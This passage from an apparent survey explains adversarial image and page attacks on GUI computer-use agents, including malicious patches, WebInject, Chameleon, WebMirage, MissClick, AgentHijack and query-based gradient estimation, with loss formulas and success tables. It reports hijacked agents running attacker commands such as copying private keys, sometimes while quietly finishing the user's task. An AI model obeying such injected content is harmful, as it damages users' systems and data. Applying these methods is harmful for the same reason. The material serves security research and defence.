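The attack never needed this rollback in the experiments. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the perturbation, which is plausible given how a parser works. A picture in which the parser finds nothing probably produces only candidate boxes with very low confidence, and nothing in the attacker's loss pushes that confidence up. The parser's output stays constant under small changes to the image, which is why it has no useful gradient. This also helps the attacker by keeping the frozen boxes and list correct while the patch changes.

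However, the check is narrower than the condition in the formula, because it covers only boxes inside the patch and would miss a caption that changed elsewhere on the screen. This probably matters little for patches optimised on many screens, since those have to work with many different lists anyway.

### From one screen to many

Aichberger and colleagues tested the patches in Windows Agent Arena, with OmniParser as the parser and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision as the model. Each patch covered about one-seventh of the screen. One target program, 33 tokens long, makes the computer run out of memory, and the other, 52 tokens long, opens a website that could get an employee fired. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's output matched the target program exactly.

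They stopped optimising when the model gave every token of the program a probability above 99%. The attack's reliability then depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so it writes the whole program. At temperature 1 it draws each token at random according to its probability, so small chances of error add up. If all 33 tokens had a probability of exactly 99%, the model would write the full program with probability $0.99^{33}$, or about 72%. For 52 tokens this falls to 59%.

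A patch for one request and one screenshot took up to 600 steps on the desktop and up to 3,000 on the social media page. Aichberger and colleagues then made universal patches from 12 requests and 12 screenshots, which give 144 combinations. Each screenshot had its own frozen boxes and list, and each step used eight combinations at random. This took up to 20,000 steps for the desktop and 28,000 for social media. The table gives success rates in percent, first at temperature 0 and then at temperature 1:

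| Patch and test | Desktop, memory | Desktop, website | Social media, memory | Social media, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tested with new requests | 91 / 66 | 78 / 33 | 57 / 31 | 100 / 46 |
| One screen, tested on new screens | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 12 screens, tested with new requests and screens | 100 / 89 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 75 | 100 / 84 |
| 12 screens, tested with a new parser as well | 59 / 36 | 40 / 24 | 62 / 29 | 98 / 71 |

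A patch made for one screen did not work on any other screen, even though it looked the same and was in the same place. The desktop screens differed in where their icons were. The perturbation evidently depended on details of the rest of the screenshot or of the parser's list.

Optimising on a dozen screens was enough to remove this dependence at temperature 0. The test was fairly easy, though, because the new screens resembled the old ones and the patch was always in full view.

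The new parser, which combined Grounding DINO with Tesseract, found different elements and described them differently. It may also have drawn boxes over the patch, since Aichberger and colleagues had only checked OmniParser's output. Each column comes from a single universal patch, so it's hard to tell why the last one lost so much less of its success than the others. The researchers expect that optimising on several parsers would raise these rates, but they didn't try it.

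An unfamiliar parser only weakened the attack, but it failed on an unfamiliar model. One patch, made for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision together in about 74,000 steps, succeeded at least 90% of the time on those versions, even at high temperatures. It failed on the fourth version, where it made the target program only slightly more likely.

An agent may also come across the patch in the middle of a task. To test this, Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, starting from an empty desktop. They inserted the patch on the site, which the agent took one to ten steps to reach. At temperature 0, the patches for the memory program succeeded on 67% of new screens and those for the website on 42%, compared with 100% when the agent saw the patch at the start. When the agent reached the patch mid-task, its prompt contained a record of its earlier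 steps and probably differed from the prompts used to make the patch.

### Imitating the colours of a monitor

The owner of a website can alter a whole page instead of one picture. In *WebInject*, first called EnvInjection, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) point out that this attacker faces another step without a gradient. The browser computes colour values for the page, and the computer then converts them using the monitor's ICC profile, a file that describes how that type of monitor should show colours. The values in a screenshot can therefore differ from those the browser computed.

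If the attacker raises only the red value of a pixel by 8, the conversion might change that to an increase of 6 in red and 1 in green. A perturbation consists of millions of such changes, and if the attacker ignores the conversion, the model receives a distorted version of all of them.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by training a separate neural network for each type of monitor to imitate the conversion. Each network is a U-Net, which turns one image into another of the same size. The training data are 16,240 pairs of images, each showing a page with random perturbations before and after the real conversion. The attacker doesn't need to own the monitor, because many ICC profiles are public and ordinary software can apply them.

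The agents in this study have no screen parser, so resizing is the only other obstacle. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rounds the width and height of a screenshot to the nearest multiple of 28, which turns 1280 by 720 pixels into 1288 by 728. Wang and colleagues replace the usual resizing code with a function that PyTorch can differentiate. The whole attack is then

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{u,\,d,\,h} -\log P\big(y \mid u,\; r(N_d(x + \delta)),\; h\big)$$

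Here $x$ is the page as the browser computes it, $N_d$ is the network that imitates monitor $d$, $r$ is the differentiable resizing function, and $y$ is the action the attacker wants. The sum runs over likely user requests $u$, monitor types $d$ and invented action histories $h$. The perturbation has the usual size bound and is zero outside the area that fits on all the monitors.

The attacker delivers the perturbation by adding code that replaces the visible page with a slightly altered picture of it. The original buttons and links stay on top of the picture but are invisible, so the page still responds normally to clicks.

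### How well the imitation works

Unlike BPDA, WebInject uses its stand-in for the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues had found that this can ruin an attack, but here it did little harm. In the table, a perturbation succeeded if the agent chose a click at exactly the position the attacker wanted, after the real colour conversion. A pop-up succeeded if the agent clicked on its banner. The rates are in percent, averaged over ten sets of web pages:

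| Model | Best pop-up with written instructions | Perturbation that ignores the conversion | WebInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 14.7 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Phi-4 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 10.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |

Sitawarin and colleagues' trained stand-ins failed on random transforms that moved parts of the image around. A monitor's colour conversion is much easier to imitate because each pixel of the screenshot depends only on the same pixel of the page.

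The zeros don't prove that the attacker needs a trained network, since the perturbations in that column ignored the conversion. BPDA with the identity function might also have worked, because the converted page still looks much like the original, but Wang and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison. The strict definition of success may also have contributed to the zeros, because a click a few pixels from the target counts as a failure.

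It's also unclear how many agents this obstacle affects. Wang and colleagues used three physical monitors and simulated two others from their colour profiles. Many agents run in a virtual machine on a server, where there may be no monitor and no colour profile to apply, in which case an attacker would have one less step to imitate.

The attack still worked well when they varied its conditions. Success fell slightly with more types of monitor, which they attribute to the smaller area that all the monitors share. Success rose to nearly 100% as they increased the size bound from 4 to 32 levels out of 255 (the main results use 16). Rewording the user's request made little difference. On one set of pages, Gemma 3 chose the attacker's click in 95.7% of cases with a reworded request and 98.8% with the original.

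However, the attacker always knew exactly what the page would look like. In the main evaluation, each perturbation was specific to one page, one request and one click, and the imitation networks had been trained on the same pages. This is more realistic for a site owner, who knows their own page, than for an advertiser. But personalised content or a different window size would change the image under the perturbation.

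Combining WebInject with a frozen parser would be difficult. Freezing the parser requires that no numbered box touch the altered region, but a whole web page is full of buttons and links. The attacker would have to alter only the empty parts of the page or account for the boxes covering some of the altered pixels.

### Pages that rearrange themselves

Someone who uploads a product photo to an online shop can't control where it appears. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for "Apple" twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. The same product appeared in a different place each time, surrounded by different products and banners.

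They tested how this affects attacks that an ordinary user of a site could carry out. For each of six shopping, social media and music sites, they generated 1,200 test pages that varied the malicious picture's position and the content around it. An attack counted as a success only if the agent's output exactly matched a command to open a web address the attacker had chosen.

One of the attacks was plain PGD on the picture alone, without any page around it. Another was their own version of malicious image patches, optimised on 12 handmade screenshots for each picture. They compared both with Chameleon, a new attack that they designed for changing pages. The table shows average success rates across the six sites, in percent:

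| Model | Plain PGD | Image patches | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.94 | 5.81 | 26.22 |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.26 | 6.81 | 32.60 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.61 | 8.64 | 16.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.42 | 11.10 | 50.07 |

Image patches worked every time on Aichberger and colleagues' new screens but about 7% of the time on OS-Atlas, a model trained to operate interfaces. Changing pages are probably the main reason, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Product photos and post covers usually take up less than one-seventh of the screen, and the models are different. Zhang and colleagues report 5,000 optimisation steps for their own attack. If they used the same number for the image patches, that was far fewer than the 20,000 to 28,000 Aichberger and colleagues used.

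These results don't cover WebInject. Zhang and colleagues left it out because an ordinary user can't alter a whole site.

A more recent experiment separates the effect of position from that of the surrounding content. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) optimised a 700 by 500 pixel patch for one place on a web page, where the model wrote the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials. When they moved the patch to eight other places around the original one, it failed in all 96 trials.

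This sensitivity probably has to do with how vision-language models divide a screenshot into small squares and turn these into tokens. If the squares are 28 pixels wide, moving a picture 10 pixels to the right changes which of its pixels share a square. A perturbation tuned to the old division may then have no effect. Liu and colleagues also blame the browser's rendering, cropping and compression for some failures of patches that had worked on stored screenshots.

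### What Chameleon changed

All the attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare use PGD with access to the model's weights. Chameleon runs PGD on many more pages and adds a second term to the loss.

To produce the pages, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each real site's source code into a template that keeps the layout but leaves the content blank. They collected an average of over 5,000 pictures and texts per site. At each step of the optimisation, the software fills the template with a random selection of these, puts the malicious picture somewhere among them and takes a screenshot. Another model writes a request that a user might make on that page. Each step uses the gradient for a different page, so the perturbation has to work on average across pages. This is the same principle as expectation over transformation (EOT), with page content as the random element.

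The second term came from looking at the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token it writes draws on each part of the input. In a successful attack, the model's attention was concentrated on the malicious picture, while in a failed one it was spread over the page. Chameleon therefore minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{out}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{in}}}$$

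Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for the target text, $\bar{A}_{\text{in}}$ is the average attention to image tokens inside the malicious picture, $\bar{A}_{\text{out}}$ is the average for the rest of the screenshot, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the averages are 0.002 inside and 0.004 outside, the ratio $\bar{A}_{\text{out}}/\bar{A}_{\text{in}}$ is 2. If the perturbation changes them to 0.016 and 0.003, the ratio falls to about 0.19. Because the ratio uses averages, not totals, a small picture isn't penalized for covering few tokens.

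The extra pages helped more than the attention term. Zhang and colleagues removed one at a time, with these average success rates in percent:

| Version of the attack | OS-Atlas | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Full Chameleon | 32.60 | 50.07 |
| 100 collected screenshots in place of generated pages | 16.68 | 34.03 |
| No attention term | 28.04 | 42.62 |

Even with 100 collected screenshots, the attack did more than twice as well as the image patches did with 12. Some of the difference comes from the attention term, but it suggests that the image patches failed mainly because they had too few examples of the page.

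Chameleon also transferred to some models that it hadn't been optimised on. UI-TARS and OS-Atlas are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL. In one test, pictures made for Qwen2-VL succeeded 14% of the time on OS-Atlas, and pictures made for OS-Atlas succeeded 19% of the time on Qwen2-VL. These results are better than those of the image patches, which failed on a fourth version of Llama 3.2. However, nothing transferred between LLaVA and the other three models.

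The test pages had new pictures and text, but they came from the same generator and templates as the training pages, so the results don't show what happens when a site changes its design. Zhang and colleagues also let an agent based on UI-TARS operate a local copy of a music site by itself, and it opened the attacker's page instead of the playlist the user had asked for. A single demonstration is little evidence of how often the attack would work. The main figures are somewhat too low, however, because exact matching counts an extra space in the command as a failure.

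### When the element numbers change too

Changing pages cause another problem when agents choose elements by number. The malicious product might be element 21 on one page and element 17 on the next. A picture that always makes the model answer "21" would then make the agent click on something else on the second page. Chameleon's original target, a fixed web address, doesn't depend on these numbers.

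Han, Li and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) with agents that use numbered or labelled elements. They changed Chameleon's target to a click on the number that the attacker's element had on one reference page, and counted a success only if the browser clicked on the attacker's element. Chameleon succeeded in 16.6% to 18.4% of cases, depending on the agent. The comparison is rather hard on Chameleon, because it gave the attack a task its developers hadn't designed it for and allowed changes of at most 16 levels per colour value, half of what they had used.

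Han and colleagues' own attack, WebMirage, rebuilds the list of elements for every page it uses. It first identifies the places on a page that are interchangeable, such as the cells of a product grid. At each step it puts the attacker's picture in one of these places, fills the others with ordinary pictures of the same kind and works out the new numbering. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,\,z}\Big[L\big(f(p,\; t_k,\; I(x + \delta,\, k,\, z)),\; y_k\big)\Big]$$

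where $x$ is the attacker's picture, $k$ is its place on the page, $z$ stands for the other pictures and $I$ is the resulting screenshot. The list $t_k$ and the target answer $y_k$ both depend on $k$. If the picture is element 17 on this page, the target is a click on 17.

As with a frozen parser, the gradient doesn't pass through the list, but here the list and the target change together from one page to the next. Because the right number keeps changing, the perturbation can't encode any particular one. It probably has to make the picture look like the best match for the user's request, leaving the model to find the number.

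WebMirage's loss also excludes any part of the model's answer that the action parser would discard. The attack's success rate ranged from 85.4% to 96.2% across the four types of agent and averaged 91.9%. These figures are for new user requests on page layouts already used to optimise the attack, so they aren't comparable with Chameleon's original results on new pages.

The attack did worst on sites for home services such as babysitting, where it succeeded in 69% to 80% of cases with one of the agents. On shopping sites, the same agent clicked on the attacker's element in at least 90% of cases. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because the pictures on home services sites are smaller and closer together, and because users often ask for something that a picture doesn't show, such as a babysitter with experience.

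## Attacks on click coordinates and executed actions

An end-to-end model maps the screenshot directly to an action, usually a pair of coordinates written as text, without a numbered list that can change from page to page. An attacker with the weights can therefore compute the gradient of any possible output token's probability with respect to every pixel. The steps that block gradients all come after the model has computed these probabilities.

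### What is still discrete

Suppose a user asks an agent to click a "Quantity" field whose centre is at (512, 340) on a grid from 0 to 1000. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the first digit, perhaps 0.93 for "5". The software picks the most probable token and feeds it back to the model, which computes the probabilities for the second digit. When the answer is complete, the action parser converts "512" and "340" to numbers, scales them to the screen and issues a click. The click's effect depends on what is under the pointer at that moment.

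The output of each of these steps can change abruptly. A digit stays the same until another digit becomes more probable. The model predicts each digit partly from the earlier ones, so changing the first digit also changes the probabilities of the later ones. The parser either recognises an action or doesn't, and a click just outside a button doesn't activate it.

Attackers avoid having to choose tokens by using teacher forcing, a technique from the training of language models. They give the model a complete answer and compute the probability of each token given the ones before it. Because the model doesn't choose any tokens, these probabilities have a gradient with respect to the pixels. To test the finished image, attackers let the model generate its answer freely.

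### Attacks on embeddings and on text

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested two attacks on models that find the place on a screenshot that an instruction refers to. The untargeted attack needs only the weights of the vision encoder $E$, the part of the model that converts an image into lists of numbers called embeddings. It pushes the embeddings of the altered screenshot as far as possible from those of the original:

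$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \lVert E(s+\delta) - E(s) \rVert_2^2$$

Coordinates don't appear in this formula. The attack relies on the rest of the model making mistakes when its input is badly distorted.

The targeted attack needs access to all the model's weights. It uses teacher forcing to raise the probability of the text that gives click coordinates in the top left corner. The attack succeeds if the model clicks within a region covering 0.04% of the screen, or about 370 pixels on a 1280 by 720 screen.

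Both attacks ran 100 steps of PGD and could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. The table gives results in percent on ScreenSpot-v2, a revised version of the ScreenSpot benchmark. At low resolution, the models received images of about 200,000 pixels, the amount SeeClick accepts.

| Model | Resolution | Correct without attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | high | 82.3 | 59.0 | 0.4 |
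| UGround | high | 86.8 | 41.3 | 9.9 |
| SeeClick | low | 52.1 | 72.7 | 76.3 |
| OS-Atlas | low | 44.9 | 63.4 | 3.7 |
| UGround | low | 70.2 | 70.9 | 23.3 |

The untargeted rate is the share of previously correct answers that the attack makes wrong. For example, UGround found 96% of text targets on high-resolution phone screenshots before the attack. The attack's success rate was 23%, so accuracy fell to about 74%.

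Ordinary disturbances such as random noise, blur and colour changes did much less damage, causing a drop of about 5% at most. Low resolution did damage on its own and also made attacks easier.

At high resolution, the targeted attack almost never worked on OS-Atlas. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because OS-Atlas outputs a box, so the attacker has to control four numbers instead of the two in UGround's output point. The tiny target region must also have lowered the success rates.

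### Turning digits into a position

The loss in the targeted attack treats coordinates like any other text, so it doesn't account for how far a click lands from its target. If the correct coordinate is 512, both 513 and 612 have one wrong digit, but a click at 513 still hits the "Quantity" field, while a click at 612 misses it by a tenth of the screen.

*MissClick* (August 2026) introduces losses that take account of where the click lands. For each digit of a coordinate, the attack computes the average of the digits from 0 to 9, weighted by their probabilities. It then multiplies each average by its decimal place and adds them up:

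$$\tilde{c} = \sum_{j} a_j \sum_{v=0}^{9} v \, p_j(v)$$

Here $p_j(v)$ is the probability that digit $j$ is $v$, and $a_j$ is 100, 10 or 1 in a three-digit coordinate. The result $\tilde{c}$, called a soft coordinate, changes smoothly with the pixels.

Suppose the model is writing the coordinate 512. For the first digit, it gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and "9" a probability of 0.1, so the average is 5.4. The second digit is certainly "1". For the third digit, "2" and "7" each have a probability of 0.5, so the average is 4.5. The soft coordinate is 540 + 10 + 4.5 = 554.5. Moving another 0.1 of probability from "5" to "9" in the first digit would raise the soft coordinate by 40, while moving 0.1 from "2" to "7" in the third digit would raise it by only 0.5. The gradient therefore concentrates the attack on the digits that move the click furthest.

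To make the agent miss, the attack maximises the squared distance between the soft click and the correct click $u$:

$$L_{\text{away}} = \lVert r(\tilde{c}) - u \rVert_2^2$$

The function $r$ turns the coordinates into a click. It takes the centre of OS-Atlas's box and leaves UGround's point unchanged.

### Why the same loss can't aim

An attacker who wants the agent to click a particular button could try to minimise the distance between the soft click and that button. But a correct average doesn't guarantee a correct digit. Suppose the target's first digit is 5, and the model gives these probabilities:

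| Digit | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The average is exactly 5, so this digit adds nothing to the distance, and changing it would not reduce that distance. But the model gives the digit 5 zero probability. It writes "1", the most probable digit, and the click lands about 400 grid units from the target.

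This problem doesn't arise when the attacker only wants to push the click away. The squared distance is largest when each digit's average is at an extreme, 0 or 9. An average can reach 0 or 9 only if all the probability is on that digit, so the average and the most probable digit are the same. When the attacker instead minimises the distance to a target in the middle of the range, many mixtures of digits give the right average.

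Earlier research on robots made the same division. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked models that control a robot arm by choosing one of 256 levels for each direction of movement. Neighbouring levels produce almost the same movement, so making the model pick just any wrong level may do little harm. For untargeted attacks, they pushed the probability-weighted average of the levels towards the most distant extreme. For targeted attacks, they directly maximised the probability of the attacker's chosen level. A small coloured patch in the camera's view raised task failure rates by up to 100% in simulation and 43% with a real robot.

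The targeted version of MissClick also works on probabilities directly. It raises the probability of each target digit $d_j$ and weights the digits by decimal place:

$$L_{\text{target}} = -\frac{\sum_j a_j \log p_j(d_j)}{\sum_j a_j}$$

For a three-digit coordinate, the first digit gets 90% of the weight, the second 9% and the third 1%. The last digit is less accurate than it would be with equal weights. On OS-Atlas, its average target probability fell from 0.36 to 0.18. This matters little because a wrong last digit moves a coordinate by at most 9 grid units, and a square target of the median size in these tests would be about 89 units wide.

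### Success on OS-Atlas and UGround

The MissClick experiments counted only tasks that the model got right before the attack. There were 1,071 of these for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround in the untargeted tests, and 769 and 801 in the targeted ones. The target was a randomly chosen element elsewhere on the same screenshot. The table compares different losses with the same number of steps and the same size bound of 16 levels. Success rates are in percent:

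| What the attack optimises | Away, OS-Atlas | Away, UGround | To target, OS-Atlas | To target, UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 58.5 | 42.2 | – | – |
| Text of the whole answer | 37.9 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Digits, equal weights | 43.9 | 27.0 | 35.2 | 50.7 |
| Digits, weighted by place | 62.7 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 62.7 |
| Distance of the soft click | 75.1 | 72.9 | 15.7 | 27.6 |

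Soft clicks gave the best results for pushing a click away but poor results for aiming it at a target. A soft click is an average, so it can be close to the target while the actual click is far away. In the failed aiming attempts on OS-Atlas, the median distance from the target was 0.028 for the soft click and 0.396 for the actual click, on a scale where the screen is 1 wide and 1 high.

The figures for embeddings are close to the 59.0% and 41.3% that Zhao and colleagues found at high resolution. Their targeted attack, which appears here as the text of the whole answer, did better than in their own tests, probably because the targets were larger. The median target covered 0.8% of the screen, 20 times the area of the corner region.

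Success also depended on the target's distance from the correct element. For the quarter of targets furthest away, the weighted loss succeeded in 32% of cases on OS-Atlas and 52% on UGround. With a smaller perturbation bound of 4 levels, the success rates on a smaller sample were still 25% on OS-Atlas and 35% on UGround.

Teacher forcing makes the attack look more successful than it is. With the target answer supplied, OS-Atlas gave the target digit the highest probability in 96% of the hundreds places, but it produced that digit in only 58% of them when it generated the answer freely. For UGround the figures were 90% and 77%. One likely reason is that each digit in the supplied answer follows correct text, while in free generation an early mistake creates a context the attack wasn't optimised for. OS-Atlas writes four numbers instead of two, so it has more chances to go wrong. This supports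 Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that boxes are harder to control.

The attacker in these experiments could perturb the whole screenshot and compute a new perturbation for each screenshot and instruction. An advertiser or someone posting a picture could do neither. The models only had to output click coordinates for a stored image, so no agent carried out the click.

The two models write each digit of a coordinate as a separate token, but some other models don't. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a model that writes a special token in place of coordinates and uses attention to select the matching squares of the screenshot. The model in *GUI-JEV* (2026) also selects a square, then selects one cell from an 8 × 8 grid inside it. If the screenshot is 40 squares wide and the model selects column 20, counting from 0, and the fourth cell from the left, the horizontal position is (8 × 20 + 3.5) / (8 ×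 40), or 0.511, which the software converts to 511.

In that design, the model still makes discrete choices and the software still rounds the result, but decimal places no longer matter. An attacker could raise the probability of the target square directly, which might be easier than steering up to six or twelve digits in a row. The MissClick experiments don't cover such models.

### Transfer, compression and blur

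Images made for one of the two models rarely steered the other, although both models are based on Qwen2-VL. Targeted attacks made on OS-Atlas succeeded on UGround in 3.4% of cases, and those made on UGround succeeded on OS-Atlas in 8.7%.

Pushing the click away transferred better, at 17.0% from OS-Atlas to UGround and 38.6% from UGround to OS-Atlas. The cruder attack on embeddings reached 54.7% from UGround to OS-Atlas, perhaps because it ignores the output format, which differs between the two models. Decoy icons don't depend on a particular model's weights in this way. In one example from their decoy study, Yang and colleagues moved a click by Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public.

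Simple processing of the screenshot also stopped most attacks. The table gives the share of original screenshots that each model got right after the processing, followed by the success rates of MissClick, all in percent:

| Processing | OS-Atlas correct | OS-Atlas away | OS-Atlas to target | UGround correct | UGround away | UGround to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 75.1 | 44.9 | 88.3 | 72.9 | 62.7 |
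| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 19.6 | 4.6 | 87.5 | 16.8 | 3.8 |
| Slight blur | 80.8 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 87.7 | 13.1 | 2.3 |

Some of the remaining untargeted successes are ordinary errors. JPEG compression alone makes OS-Atlas fail on at least 6% of the screenshots it previously got right, and the test counts these failures as successes for the attacker. The optimisation also did not include compression or blur, so the steep fall in success is weak evidence about an attacker who does include them.

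### Three layers of success

A click or command in the model's output harms the user only if the agent carries it out. Earlier, Aichberger and colleagues had scored their malicious image patches by whether the model wrote the right text. In AgentHijack (September 2026), Liu and colleagues followed the attack further and measured success at three layers:

- At the text layer, the model's output contains the attacker's complete target text.
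- At the action layer, the action parser turns the output into the intended action, which here means opening a terminal and entering a command.
- At the environment layer, a check of the computer afterwards finds the intended change.

The attacker's 15 goals covered confidentiality, integrity and availability. They included copying a private key to another folder, altering a configuration file and stopping a service. Liu and colleagues combined each goal with four harmless user requests and two web pages they controlled, a GitHub project page and a copy of a Chinese developer blog. They ran each of the resulting 120 cases once on each of five agents, for a total of 600 runs. For each agent, they optimised the patches on the model that the agent used.

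Of the 600 cases, 507 reached the text layer, 282 the action layer and 122 the environment layer. The table gives the rates for each agent in percent:

| Agent's model | Text | Action | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

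The agents failed in different ways. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the parser couldn't use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. UI-TARS produced the target text every time but then misclicked or repeated the same actions, and the attack never changed anything on the computer.

In some successful attacks, the agent ran the attacker's command and then finished the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

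The drop from the text rate to the action rate is hard to interpret. The paper lists the text rate among its online results but elsewhere calls it an offline measurement, made before the patch was on a live page. It also describes cases in which the model produced the target text offline but only a single click or an unrelated action online. Some of the drop that seems to come from the action parser may therefore come from how the browser renders the page.

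All four user requests required the agent to open a terminal, which was also the first step of the attacker's action. This probably made the attack easier. An agent that was only comparing prices would have to depart much further from its task to carry out the same action.

The attack depended on both the exact pattern of the patch and the exact position it was trained for. Random patches didn't reliably produce the target text, and pieces of ordinary screenshots never triggered the attack.

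### What a single success rate hides

The choice of layer alone can change the result from 84.5% to 20.3%, or from 100% to 0% for UI-TARS. MissClick's rates belong somewhere near the action layer, because it counts a click in the right place as a success even if the click has no consequence. Nearly every output in those experiments was valid, since a pair of numbers is easy to format, but an agent has many more chances to fail when it has to produce a terminal command.

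Even at the environment layer, an average can depend heavily on the choice of agents. In AgentHijack, Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successes, and the success rate for the other four agents is 11.5%. The larger Qwen3.5-9B had a much lower rate than Qwen3.5-4B with the same surrounding software. But each model had its own patches, so the difference could come from how well the optimisation went as well as from the model.

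A low rate at the last layer also doesn't show whether the agent resisted the attack or just failed to carry it out. Studies of written instructions planted on web pages have measured attempts and completions separately. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that agents began to follow such instructions in 16% to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in at most 17%. They concluded that the agents weren't yet capable enough to finish the task. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that agents attempted the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases, more often than they completed it.

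That kind of protection disappears as agents improve. In later, more realistic tests by Liao and colleagues, where the agent had to find its own way to the planted text, the attack succeeded in 83% of cases against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Claude Opus 4.6, which had stronger defences. UI-TARS's 0% rate in AgentHijack seems to reflect the same lack of ability. In all 120 cases, UI-TARS wrote text that an agent better at using a terminal might carry out.

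Newer models have also become better at ignoring content planted on a page. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) measured how often agents clicked on planted pop-ups, adverts and similar content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 69.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1.9%. But when the attacker's text was part of the user's request, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 32.9% of the time. Its overall attack success rate of 15.2% combines both kinds of attack, so it overstates the danger from web pages and understates the danger from a tampered request.

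## Attacks that use no gradients

Companies keep the weights of the leading commercial agents secret, so outsiders can't compute gradients. But anyone with an account can submit a screenshot and see how the agent responds. An attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing the responses to many slightly different screenshots. Other attackers search for meaningful content that misleads the agent, such as an icon or a message, instead of making faint pixel changes.

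### Estimating a gradient from outputs

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, estimate the gradient by changing every colour value at once in random patterns. The attacker adds a pattern to the image and queries the system, then subtracts the same pattern from the image, queries again, and compares the two losses. With $q$ patterns, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + h u_i) - L(x - h u_i)}{2h}\, u_i$$

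Here $x$ is the current image. Each pattern $u_i$ contains one random number per colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $h$ sets how strongly the pattern changes the image. If adding a pattern gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the pattern gets a positive weight in the estimate. The attacker then moves the image in the direction opposite to the estimate.

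An image with only two colour values shows why this works. Suppose the loss rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in the first value and falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in the second. Along the pattern (1, −1), the loss rises by 0.4 per unit, and multiplying the pattern by that rise gives (0.4, −0.4). Along (1, 1), it rises by 0.2, which gives (0.2, 0.2). The average of the two results is (0.3, −0.1), which is the gradient. The match is exact because these two patterns are at right angles, whereas random patterns give the right answer only on average.

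With 20 patterns, each step takes 41 queries, 40 for the estimate and one to check the updated image. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels has 6,220,800 colour values, so raising and lowering each one separately would take about 12.4 million queries. At one query a second, a step takes 41 seconds with random patterns and 144 days without them.

The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the accuracy of the gradient estimate does. For a smooth loss, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{q/d}$, where $q$ is the number of patterns, $d$ is the number of colour values, and a similarity of 1 would mean the same direction. With 20 patterns and 6.2 million values, it is about 0.002, so each step makes very little progress and the attack may need a great many steps. An attacker can make the estimate more accurate by using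 more patterns, or by searching for a coarse pattern with few values and enlarging it to cover the image.

### Why random changes help with a step function

Many of an agent's outputs change in jumps, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a text reader outputs "8" when a certain colour value is below 130 and "3" otherwise. The attacker wants "3", so the loss is 1 for "8" and 0 for "3". If the value is 128, raising it to 129 leaves the loss at 1.

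The average loss under random changes behaves differently. If the attacker adds random amounts with a standard deviation of 4, some of them push the value past 130, and they do so more often from 129 than from 128. Ignoring the rounding of pixel values, the average loss for three sizes of random change is:

| Standard deviation | Average loss at 128 | Average loss at 129 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
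| 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.691 | 0.599 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.508 | 0.504 | 0.004 |

In general, the averaged loss is

$$L_h(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x + hu)\big]$$

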